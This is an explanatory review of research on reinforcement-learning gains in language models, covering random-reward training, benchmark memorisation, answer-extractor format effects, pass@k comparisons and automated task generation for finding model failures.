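Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, during training that rewarded wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers conclude that the Qwen model learned to go straight from a question to a stored answer and lost some of its general command of language.

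They traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20 of the network, with later layers adapting to the result. To test this, they restored the original weights in the parts of those three layers that are thought to store facts. Accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent on MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, and from 88 to 72 percent on leaked questions from Minerva Math. It stayed at 70 percent on questions from LiveMathBench.

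The untrained model scored 78 percent on the same leaked MATH-500 questions, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. That 78 percent is puzzling because Yan and colleagues define leaked questions as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Apparently the model could already answer many of them under slightly different conditions. Defining leaked questions this way also assumes part of the conclusion, since a question would count as leaked even if the model had always worked out the answer correctly and only now wrote it readably.

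In a more selective test, the researchers used a classifier to flag prompts that looked memorised, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those prompts only. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, and 19 of the 128 became wrong. It flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Some of the gain on MATH-500 therefore seems to depend on memory. But the other 109 answers stayed correct, and halving the activity of a few neurons may not stop retrieval completely, so the test doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from memory.

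On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly whether the rewards were true, wrong or random, and it improved on the same questions in all three cases. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to format or latent ability.

### How coin tosses can change a model

Memory may explain what the model retrieves, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would lead the model to retrieve anything. Most of these experiments use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, so training makes the first and third attempts more likely and the others less likely.

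A fair coin is as likely to produce the rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 as 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the two sets push the model in exactly opposite directions. Mao and colleagues prove that the expected update, before the optimiser adjusts it, is therefore zero. This counts against a suggestion by Prabhudesai and colleagues that updates from correct attempts add up while those from incorrect attempts cancel out, because the coin penalises a correct attempt as often as it rewards one.

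Shao and colleagues instead point to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than, say, 20 percent in one round. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02, but it can't reach the upper limit because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore stop a likely token from becoming less likely but not from becoming more likely, which favours whatever the model already tends to write.

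*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias is too small to provide a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain (as summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 survey of training with unreliable rewards). Mao and colleagues have direct evidence that clipping is not necessary for such gains. In an early set of 55 runs, they recorded no token outside the clipping limits at any of the 27,500 steps, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four attempts gained more than ten points.

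Even when the average update is zero, each run drifts, and the directions it can drift in depend on the model and the prompts. Some runs may strengthen a useful habit by chance while others destroy it. This account predicts large differences between runs, but no improvement on average.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use a model's response to random rewards to measure what it could learn to do. They define *reachability* as the best average score that further training can achieve under fixed conditions:

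Reach_B(θ₀) = sup E[J(A_B(θ₀; U))].

Here θ₀ is the starting model, *B* is the training budget and *U* is the randomness in a run. A_B(θ₀; U) is the trained model that procedure *A* produces, and *J* is a model's score. E averages over *U*, and "sup" takes the best result among the permitted procedures. Subtracting the starting score J(θ₀) gives the reachable gain.

Mao and colleagues allow only procedures that don't use an answer key, so that they don't measure the effects of teaching. Training with random rewards meets this condition, so its average gain is a lower bound on the gain that allowed procedures can achieve. Such a gain would mean that the model had become better at using information already in the question.

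Their theorem states what random rewards exclude. Let *R* be the reward for an attempt, *C* whether the attempt is correct, *X* the problem and *H* everything that has happened in training so far. If every reward is an independent toss of the same coin, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

which means that the reward carries no information about whether the attempt is correct. The theorem adds that changing the answer key would make no difference to training.

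Two training runs that start from the same model and use the same random draws stay identical if neither uses its answer key, even when the keys differ. For 563 + 247 − 189, one key might give the correct answer, 621, and the other 631. Both models still write the same attempts, receive the same rewards and make the same update at every step.

The theorem doesn't cover how people use the results. Choosing the best of eight runs by test score can reveal up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the answers, and one bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent run from a failed one. Average scores are therefore better evidence than best scores. Mao and colleagues also used 1,224 exploratory runs to choose some of their training settings.

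### Random rewards at different stages of training

OLMo-2 7B suits this kind of study because its developers published copies of the model, called checkpoints, from throughout its training. After pre-training on 3,896 billion tokens, the model went through *mid-training* on a smaller, selected mixture of data that included grade-school mathematics. Mao and colleagues trained each of 37 checkpoints for 500 steps on computer-generated word problems, four times with true rewards and eight times with random ones. They then tested each trained model on 200 other problems. The table gives the average score in percent, with the best run's score in brackets.

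| Checkpoint | Before | After true rewards | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 (8.5) | 3.0 (4.5) |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 (55.0) | 3.0 (4.0) |
| 3,896 billion, end of pre-training | 2.5 | 82.0 (90.5) | 6.8 (13.0) |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5 | 99.4 (100) | 40.3 (77.5) |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0 | 99.4 (100) | 7.3 (20.0) |
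| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5 | 99.4 (100) | 13.8 (23.5) |

The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5 percent, but their best runs with true rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent, respectively. Mao and colleagues call a model *dormant* if neither true nor random rewards help, *receptive* if only true rewards do, and *autodidactic*, or self-taught, if random rewards help too.

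The evidence for the last stage is uneven. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, but the gain came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The other four finished between 2.5 and 17.5 percent. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and was above 10 at three checkpoints and below zero at four.

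A program generated the problems, so the model is unlikely to have answered from memory. But it had probably practised the method, because mid-training included similar problems. Mao and colleagues count this as part of the ability they want to measure.

Another task used facts about invented people. For example, the model might be told that B is A's teacher and where B lives, then asked where A's teacher lives. With true rewards, the 462-billion-token checkpoint rose from 3.0 to about 97 percent on this task, although it had barely improved in arithmetic. With random rewards, the best mid-training runs reached 81 percent, but the average run got worse at all four mid-training checkpoints tested. At the first of these, the average fell from 55.0 to 18.2 percent.

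*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a different explanation for why later checkpoints respond more to random rewards. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong attempts, so random rewards go to fewer of them. To test whether this is enough to explain the difference, Mao and colleagues gave the last checkpoint of pre-training and the first checkpoint of mid-training identical responses with identical random rewards.

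When trained on responses written by the pre-training checkpoint, the pre-training checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. On responses written by the mid-training checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The coin rewarded the same wrong attempts for both, so the difference must come from the models. However, only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more in either direction, not that it improved more.

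### The maths instruction and the answer format

Every arithmetic prompt included an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final number after four hash marks. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept this instruction but replaced the problem with random tokens, then trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards in 32 separate runs. The checkpoint scored 20.5 percent on real problems before these runs, and the best run reached 68.5 percent. In 32 other runs they removed the instruction as well, and no score went above 23 percent.

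But keeping the instruction did not reliably help. Only four of the 32 runs gained more than ten points, eight ended at 5 percent or lower, and the average fell to 17.5. The clearest finding is that the model changed more with the instruction than without it, for better or worse. The prompts without the instruction also lacked digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction was not the only difference.

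Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each had eight runs with the instruction and eight without it. With the instruction, four Qwen runs and one Llama run gained more than ten points, and the best Qwen run reached 91.5 percent. No run without the instruction gained more than ten points. Contamination is unlikely to explain these gains, since the models were trained on random tokens and tested on newly generated problems.

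Learning the format might explain the improvement, because the prompt describes how to lay out the answer. Mao and colleagues did not test a format-only reward, but they did rescore some of the results with a stricter answer extractor. Their main, lenient extractor accepts the last number in the text if it finds no clearer answer, while the strict one accepts only a number on its own line after the hash marks. Fifteen of the random-reward runs on real problems had finished at 50 percent or more under lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, all fifteen fell below 50 percent and eleven scored zero, so the models had not improved by learning the format in the prompt.

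The models could still have learned another layout that the lenient extractor parses more easily. Some untrained models answer the question, then write a new one and start answering it, and the extractor may take a number from the second answer. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the score of the last pre-training checkpoint rose from 2.5 to 41.5 percent. About half of its 79.5-point gain from true rewards could therefore come from learning to stop after the first answer. The same problem may have affected the two checkpoints that both started at 3.5 percent, so they might have differed in ability despite their equal scores.

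By contrast, the first mid-training checkpoint's score hardly changed under the new rule, from 13.5 to 14.5 percent, so it was not losing many points to invented questions. In the experiment with shared responses, random rewards raised its average under this rule to 38 or 39 percent, and learning when to stop is unlikely to explain that gain. But the last pre-training checkpoint had scored about as high before any random rewards. The share of the mid-training checkpoint's responses with a marked final answer also fell, from 93.5 to about 50 percent. Early mid-training may have taught the model a way of presenting answers that interfered with its arithmetic, and random updates may have undone this in some runs. None of the experiments tests this directly.

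Mao and colleagues concede that the model "may simply learn a better decoding strategy" that produces correct responses more reliably. They call this shallow but still a capability. It would also count as latent here, because coin-toss rewards cannot have taught the model that strategy. To find out how much else the training changes, they propose measuring pass@k at different values of k and checking whether the model answers equivalent questions consistently.

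## Scoring the same outputs again and sampling the starting model more often

Measuring pass@k requires only more samples from the models before and after training. Rescoring stored answers with a second extractor requires no new samples. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use one or both checks. Their models were trained on human-written problems, so the figures don't transfer directly to self-play, although researchers could run the same checks there.

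### One set of outputs, two extractors

Lyu turned the comparison behind Anna's question into a general measure. Let *h* be an extractor copied from public code and ω a *fixed extractor*, which reads both models' answers by the same broad rules. Writing acc(RL, *h*) for the accuracy that *h* gives the model after reinforcement learning, the definitions are

reported gain = acc(RL, *h*) − acc(base, *h*);

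fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω);

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain;

format share = format gain / reported gain.

On the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 9.8. The format gain is the difference, 20.8 points, or 68 percent of the reported gain.

The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it marks the output wrong. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs and 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 contained an answer, usually a whole option written out on its own line. An extractor published with Qwen2.5-Math can read that form, and it found the correct answer in 43 of the 56.

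With that extractor, the gain on the same 500 questions was only 1.0 point. With another, which looks for a line such as "Answer: B", the score fell by 1.8 points. So the answers probably improved by less than 9.8 points, and the format share is higher than 68 percent.

Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of base and trained models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These multiple-choice tests cover much more than mathematics, the subject of the models' training. Across 46 combinations of model pair, test, prompt and extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Lyu calculated a format share of 82 percent from the summed gains, so that combinations with tiny gains could not dominate.

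Among outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 27 percent of those from the base models and 58 percent of those from the trained models contained a boxed answer. Prompts that asked for a box narrowed this difference but did not remove it. The format share was 79 percent with that request and 86 percent without it.

To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote each one. A third model settled their disagreements. The format share was 77 percent by their readings, compared with 82 percent by the fixed extractor. When the extractor had found a letter, the readers almost always found the same one. When it had found nothing, they recovered correct answers more often from the trained models, which is why their share is lower. The sample is too small to tell whether the two shares differ, and no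 person has checked the readings.

A gain can come from better presentation even when the format share is low. In a pilot with a different prompt, one pair's share on MMLU was only 31 percent, but the base model gave no readable answer in 45 percent of its outputs, compared with 24 percent for the trained model. Among the outputs with a readable answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8 and 56.7 percent. Most of the gain classed as real under the fixed extractor therefore came from the trained model giving a readable answer more often.

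### Where the format gain disappears

The 82 percent figure comes from models with 7 billion parameters, and the three Qwen pairs account for nearly all of it. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the share was 2 percent, with a margin of roughly 20 points either way. When asked for a box, the larger base model used one in 99 percent of its outputs, so training could do little to improve its use of the format. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40 percent would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, size may not explain the lower share, because the larger pair also came from a different laboratory and used a different training method.

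The format gain was also close to zero on mathematics questions with free-form answers, the domain the models had trained on. Both the base and the trained models put about 96 percent of their readable answers in boxes. The average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. This is a reason to check before dismissing gains in mathematics as formatting, especially since much of the evidence for self-play comes from mathematics tests.

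The format share also depends on the extractor. Lyu applied extractors that look first for a box to multiple-choice tests on which their developers don't use them. The share was about 84 percent for the two that read only the box, but 56 percent for the one from Qwen2.5-Math, which also reads letters in the text. The 82 percent therefore doesn't estimate how inflated published results are. But Lyu found that 13 of 17 comparable published results came from reading answers out of generated text, so the same problem could affect them.

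A fixed extractor can also get the direction of a change wrong. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved the answers to places that the fixed extractor didn't cover, and the measured score fell by 19 points. Among the answers that the extractor did find, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model.

### Starting scores that are too low

Other parts of an evaluation besides the extractor can make a starting model look weak. Most of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined, including Shao and colleagues' paper on random rewards, reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did in a better evaluation. The likely causes include the wrong prompt format, poor answer parsing, an unsuitable sampling temperature and a tight limit on output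 length.

For example, Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised evaluation in which the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.3 percent on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues had measured 49.4 percent. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4. But the smaller figure compares scores from two different evaluations, and better settings might have raised the trained model's score as well. Both models need to be scored in the same way to settle the question, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs.

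*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training meets the minimum standard set by Chandak and colleagues, which is to beat few-shot prompting.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Before training, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| After training, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
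| After training, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, examples in the prompt recovered 97 percent of the gain from training. On the harder problems in MATH-500, they recovered 36 percent. So training passes this test on GSM8K but only barely on MATH-500.

Wang and Heckel (2026), whose work Lyu summarises, adapted every model to a benchmark's format and type of question before comparing them. Most of the difference between the base models and their further-trained versions then disappeared.

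### Format changes first

Du and colleagues also examined a model's activations during training. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in this case 32 out of 12,288. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and 12 later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

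Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared in a box or between answer tags. Du and colleagues scored its outputs in three ways. *Strict accuracy* requires a correct answer in one of these two formats, *lenient accuracy* requires only a correct answer, and the *tag rate* is the share of outputs that use either format, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
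|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Strict accuracy rose by 12.5 points, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, in which case 3.3 points is four questions, well within the margin of error. In one sample problem, the model already got the correct answer, 7, before training, and training mainly taught it to add the tags.

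The features that training strengthened most were active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps. About 86 percent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the starting model's activations without training it. The starting model then matched the trained model on all three scores, as the last row of the table shows.

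Du and colleagues describe these features as formatting, but some of them could also affect reasoning. A model that starts a new line for each step, for example, may calculate more reliably.

Longer training seems to have improved the answers themselves. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The tag rate had reached 98.3 percent, and strict accuracy was also 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues interpret the increase in lenient accuracy as a modest gain in reasoning.

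The starting point for this gain is unclear. The text describes the run as continuing from where earlier training had levelled off, but the results table labels the starting row "base", and that row's tag rate of 10.8 percent is much closer to the untrained model's than to the trained model's. The increase may therefore cover all of the training, not just the last 2,000 steps. The increase is about 13 questions out of 120, and some of it could still come from format, because the lenient extractor falls back on the last number in the output, which isn't always the model's answer.

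### Counting what the starting model can sometimes solve

A gain in lenient accuracy could still come from an ability that the starting model used only occasionally. Pass@k tests for this by giving both models many attempts. With *n* attempts at a problem, *c* of them correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model attempts 563 + 247 − 189 four times and gets 621 once. Its pass@1 is 1/4. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and three of them miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 1/2. Pass@4 is 1. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

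A model can improve at *k* = 1 and get worse at large *k*, as the model trained on majority votes did in the earlier example with 100 questions.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with known answers and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

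| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 steps, the model solved nearly three times as many of the 821 new problems on a single attempt as it had before training. But with 256 attempts, it solved about 43 fewer than before training. The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones, so by then the model was mostly getting better at problems it had already seen.

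On AIME 2024, the trained version of the same base model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions scored well above its base model at every *k*, which suggests that pass@k can detect new learning.

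The evidence that starting models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the new problems at *k* = 256. Three of the trained models were slightly ahead of the starting model and three were slightly behind. On MATH-500, all six were slightly ahead. Trained models fell further behind the starting model after longer training.

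### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can also find an answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include it 99 percent of the time. A high pass@k on such tests is weak evidence of ability unless somebody checks the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues partly checked whether the base model was guessing. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that it could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18, and the pass@k curves followed a similar pattern. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The samples are small, but they show that the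 base model was not only guessing.

Code is a better test, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code as in mathematics. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflicting result from AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning. Its advantage on a programming test persisted as *k* grew, and its developers concluded that the starting model was probably guessing on other tests. The two results come from different models and different training, so guessing alone may not explain the disagreement.

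### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If two of four attempts give the right answer but only one of those has correct reasoning, ordinary pass@2 is 5/6 and CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning several times per attempt. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every *k* up to 1,024, even though the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k. The difference was largest on AIME 2025, where contamination is not a concern. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC because the base model could already solve the problems within a few attempts. Training did not improve results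 on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning 30 percent of the time, and 20 percent of attempts use valid reasoning. The average reward is 0.42. Attempts with valid reasoning earn on average 0.48 more than this, and the others earn 0.12 less. GRPO makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, so rewarding only the answer also favours valid reasoning.

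This argument is compatible with elicitation. It explains how training makes valid reasoning more common in a model that already produces it sometimes, but if the model never does, this training has nothing to reinforce. The argument also fails if a flawed shortcut produces the right answer more reliably than proper reasoning, as Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The AIME results are harder to reconcile with the view that training only makes existing solutions more frequent, since the difference persists at 1,024 attempts. But the judge may account for part of that difference. It had to reject incomplete as well as incorrect reasoning, so a base model that skips steps would lose points even if it could solve the problem. The researchers checked some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, but they tested only one trained model this way.

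Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the training themselves. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Longer training and newer results

In another reply to Yue and colleagues, the developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged training, argued in 2025 that most experiments stop too early and cover only one subject. Wen, Liu and colleagues reported that new reasoning patterns emerged but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' own experiment, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, but that run lasted only 450 steps and used only mathematics. Du and colleagues' longer run raised lenient accuracy, though they didn't report how its pass@k changed.

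They did sample repeatedly from another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They picked 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong on its default attempt before training and right afterwards, then gave the starting model 64 attempts at each.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k before training (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The starting model solved all 29 problems at least once. It needed only four attempts to solve most of them, so it already had these abilities but used them unreliably, rather than succeeding by rare luck. But with a sample of only 29, up to about a tenth of such problems could still be beyond the starting model. They are also grade-school problems, which a mathematics model is especially likely to be able to solve already. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position,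 claiming in its title that training can extend reasoning capacity "beyond the base model".

### What this means for self-written problems

In Yue and colleagues' experiment with human-written problems, single-attempt accuracy kept rising while pass@256 fell. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run of R-Zero, single-attempt accuracy and pass@8 both fell, so the model was not becoming more reliable by losing variety in the late rounds of self-play.

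The results on extractors matter most for self-play gains on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject. For example, part of OctoThinker's gain on GPQA-Diamond under DiagEvo seemed to come from format. If the developers kept the outputs, scoring them again with a second extractor could show how much, without further training. Sampling OctoThinker more often would be less informative on that test, because each question has only four options and repeated random guesses will soon include the right answer.

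## Using a model's own questions to test it without training

Extra sampling and a second extractor both need existing questions, but a model can also write its own test, attempt it and grade the attempts. Because its parameters stay fixed, a correct answer reflects something the model could already produce. The model may still have memorised the answer, and a scorer may still misread the answer's format. Using the same model to write the questions and grade the answers also adds a new risk, since the weaknesses that the test should reveal may affect the questions and the grading.

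### A search for new tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" model invent tasks to test a "subject" model, which could be the same model. The scientist corresponds to the proposer in self-play.

Their program keeps an *archive* of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!" In each round, the proposer receives a random sample from the archive and writes a new *task family* in Python. The code contains instructions, a scoring rule and several versions of one kind of task. If a task has a single correct answer, code checks the response; otherwise, GPT-4o judges it. The proposer also reviews its code and adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the tested model solves the task.

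The program then finds the archived tasks closest in meaning to the new one, and the proposer decides whether the new task differs from them in an interesting way. This filter counteracts the tendency of self-written problems to become less varied over long training runs. If the task passes, the tested model attempts it several times, reasoning step by step. The program records a capability if the model consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

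In the main run, GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, including puzzles, code, mathematics and legal interpretation, at about $0.10 per task. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It reversed and capitalised the words but didn't replace "dog". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its particular failures are mostly of historical interest.

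Paid survey participants judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They also graded GPT-4o's responses, and the automatic scores agreed with their grades at an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses passed by the scorer that people also accepted) and recall (the share of responses accepted by people that the scorer also passed).

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that passed everything would reach 0.82 if people accepted 70 percent of the responses. The automatic scorer leaned slightly towards passing wrong responses, and agreement was lowest on tasks that participants rated very difficult. Participants may have made mistakes on those tasks too, so the lower agreement does not show how often the scorer was wrong.

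### The proposer's blind spots

After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new, so the search had not exhausted even the tasks GPT-4o could propose. Repeated runs ended with similar collections. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives a stable profile of a model, but a proposer that always missed the same kinds of tasks would also produce similar collections.

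Changing the proposer is a better check. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, the run produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. They covered most of the areas GPT-4o had explored and added others, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. The proposer also filters tasks for novelty, so a more lenient filter could explain part of the increase. But the new subjects show that GPT-4o's own tasks had left some of its abilities untested.

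The choice of subjects depends less on which model is being tested. GPT-4o wrote 1,395 new tasks for Llama 3 8B in broadly the same categories, but adjusted the difficulty to the weaker model. Llama failed to rotate a three-by-three grid of numbers, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. GPT-4o could not have read about these failures, because its training data ended before Llama 3 8B came out.

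Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to improve coverage by having OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities before writing 8,529 tasks. Because testing every capability is expensive, they also fitted a statistical model that predicts the score on one capability from the scores on others with similar descriptions. Researchers can use this model to select the next capability to test, based on which one would most reduce the model's overall uncertainty.

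A plan like this makes gaps easier to see because a person can read through its list of 78 capabilities, but the list still comes from one model. The researchers also found that many tasks within a capability were similar, so the 8,529 tasks may contain far fewer separate tests of ability.

### Searching for failures

Several systems from 2026 use the results of earlier questions to find more failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from benchmark questions and build a tree of new ones. The program can either move to a subject it has rarely tested or write close variants of an existing question. When it chooses which question *v* to develop from its parent *u*, it picks the highest value of

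failure rate(*v*) + β · √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)),

where *N* counts how often the program has already expanded a question. The first term favours questions whose variants often defeat the model. The second favours questions that the program has seldom explored, and β sets the balance.

When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 71 to 90 percent of them wrong, depending on the benchmark the search started from, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36 to 46 percent wrong. These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search is designed to move towards failures. The variety of failures it found is more informative. The search exposed ten clusters of related failures in DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with four from existing benchmarks.

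*ProEval* (2026) describes a similar search in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models. Searches guided by earlier results found many more failures than random question-writing, especially in mathematics. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports finding 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing in tests of a meeting assistant. The question-writers and the assistant both came from the GPT-5.2 family, so the researchers checked the automatic grading against judges from another family, Claude Sonnet 4.

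Sakana AI, a Japanese company, uses the task generator of Lu and colleagues to develop models as well as test them. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, by Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), a large model writes increasingly difficult tasks, and a program merges and alters the weights of smaller models to produce a group with varied strengths. On existing benchmarks, the share of questions solved by at least one model in a group of eight was on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the share a single instruction-tuned model solved at least once in eight attempts. The tasks therefore helped to select models that complement one another, but repeatedly sampling one model achieved nearly as much.

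### Tasks that are badly posed

A search for failures also tends to find faulty tasks. If a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will appear to fail, and a program that bases new questions on past failures will write more questions like it. *ProbeLLM* reduces this risk by accepting only questions with a definite answer, which the question-writing model can check with Python or a web search.

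A response to a faulty task can also be mistaken for a success. Lu and colleagues present one GPT-4o response as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task gives three views of an object. The front view is a square, four units on each side, under a triangle three units high, for a total height of seven units, but the side view is only five units tall. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high with a total height of five. If the four units refer only to the object's footprint, the views can fit a pyramid on a block two units high, but GPT-4o did not mention a block. The example is therefore weak evidence of spatial reasoning.

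A flawed task can still reveal a real failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a task that required GPT-4o to make a cipher by assigning the 26 letters to ten colour words. Nobody could decode such a cipher reliably, because several letters must share a colour. But GPT-4o used animal names instead of colours, which broke the instructions regardless of that flaw.

Afkanpour and colleagues measured how well a model can filter out wrong answer keys. They had o4-mini write and solve each problem, then check its solution in a separate pass. People worked through 180 of the problems by hand and found that 172 of the solutions were correct. The model had accepted 158 of these and wrongly rejected 14. It had also rejected seven of the eight wrong solutions, so only one of the 159 accepted problems had a wrong answer key.

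This is a good result for a model checking its own work, although eight errors are too few to give a precise rate, and mathematics is easier to check than most subjects. If the check rejects hard problems more often than easy ones, the finished test will be easier than the one the model wrote. Some rejections happened because the program that extracted the answers could not read answers longer than one line. Some problems also referred to earlier problems that the tested model would not see.

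Dai and colleagues remove every task that none of their models can solve. This eliminates many impossible tasks, but also valid tasks that are too hard for all the models. The filter is suitable for finding useful differences between models, but it would be a poor choice for finding the limits of the best model.

### Models that disagree with themselves

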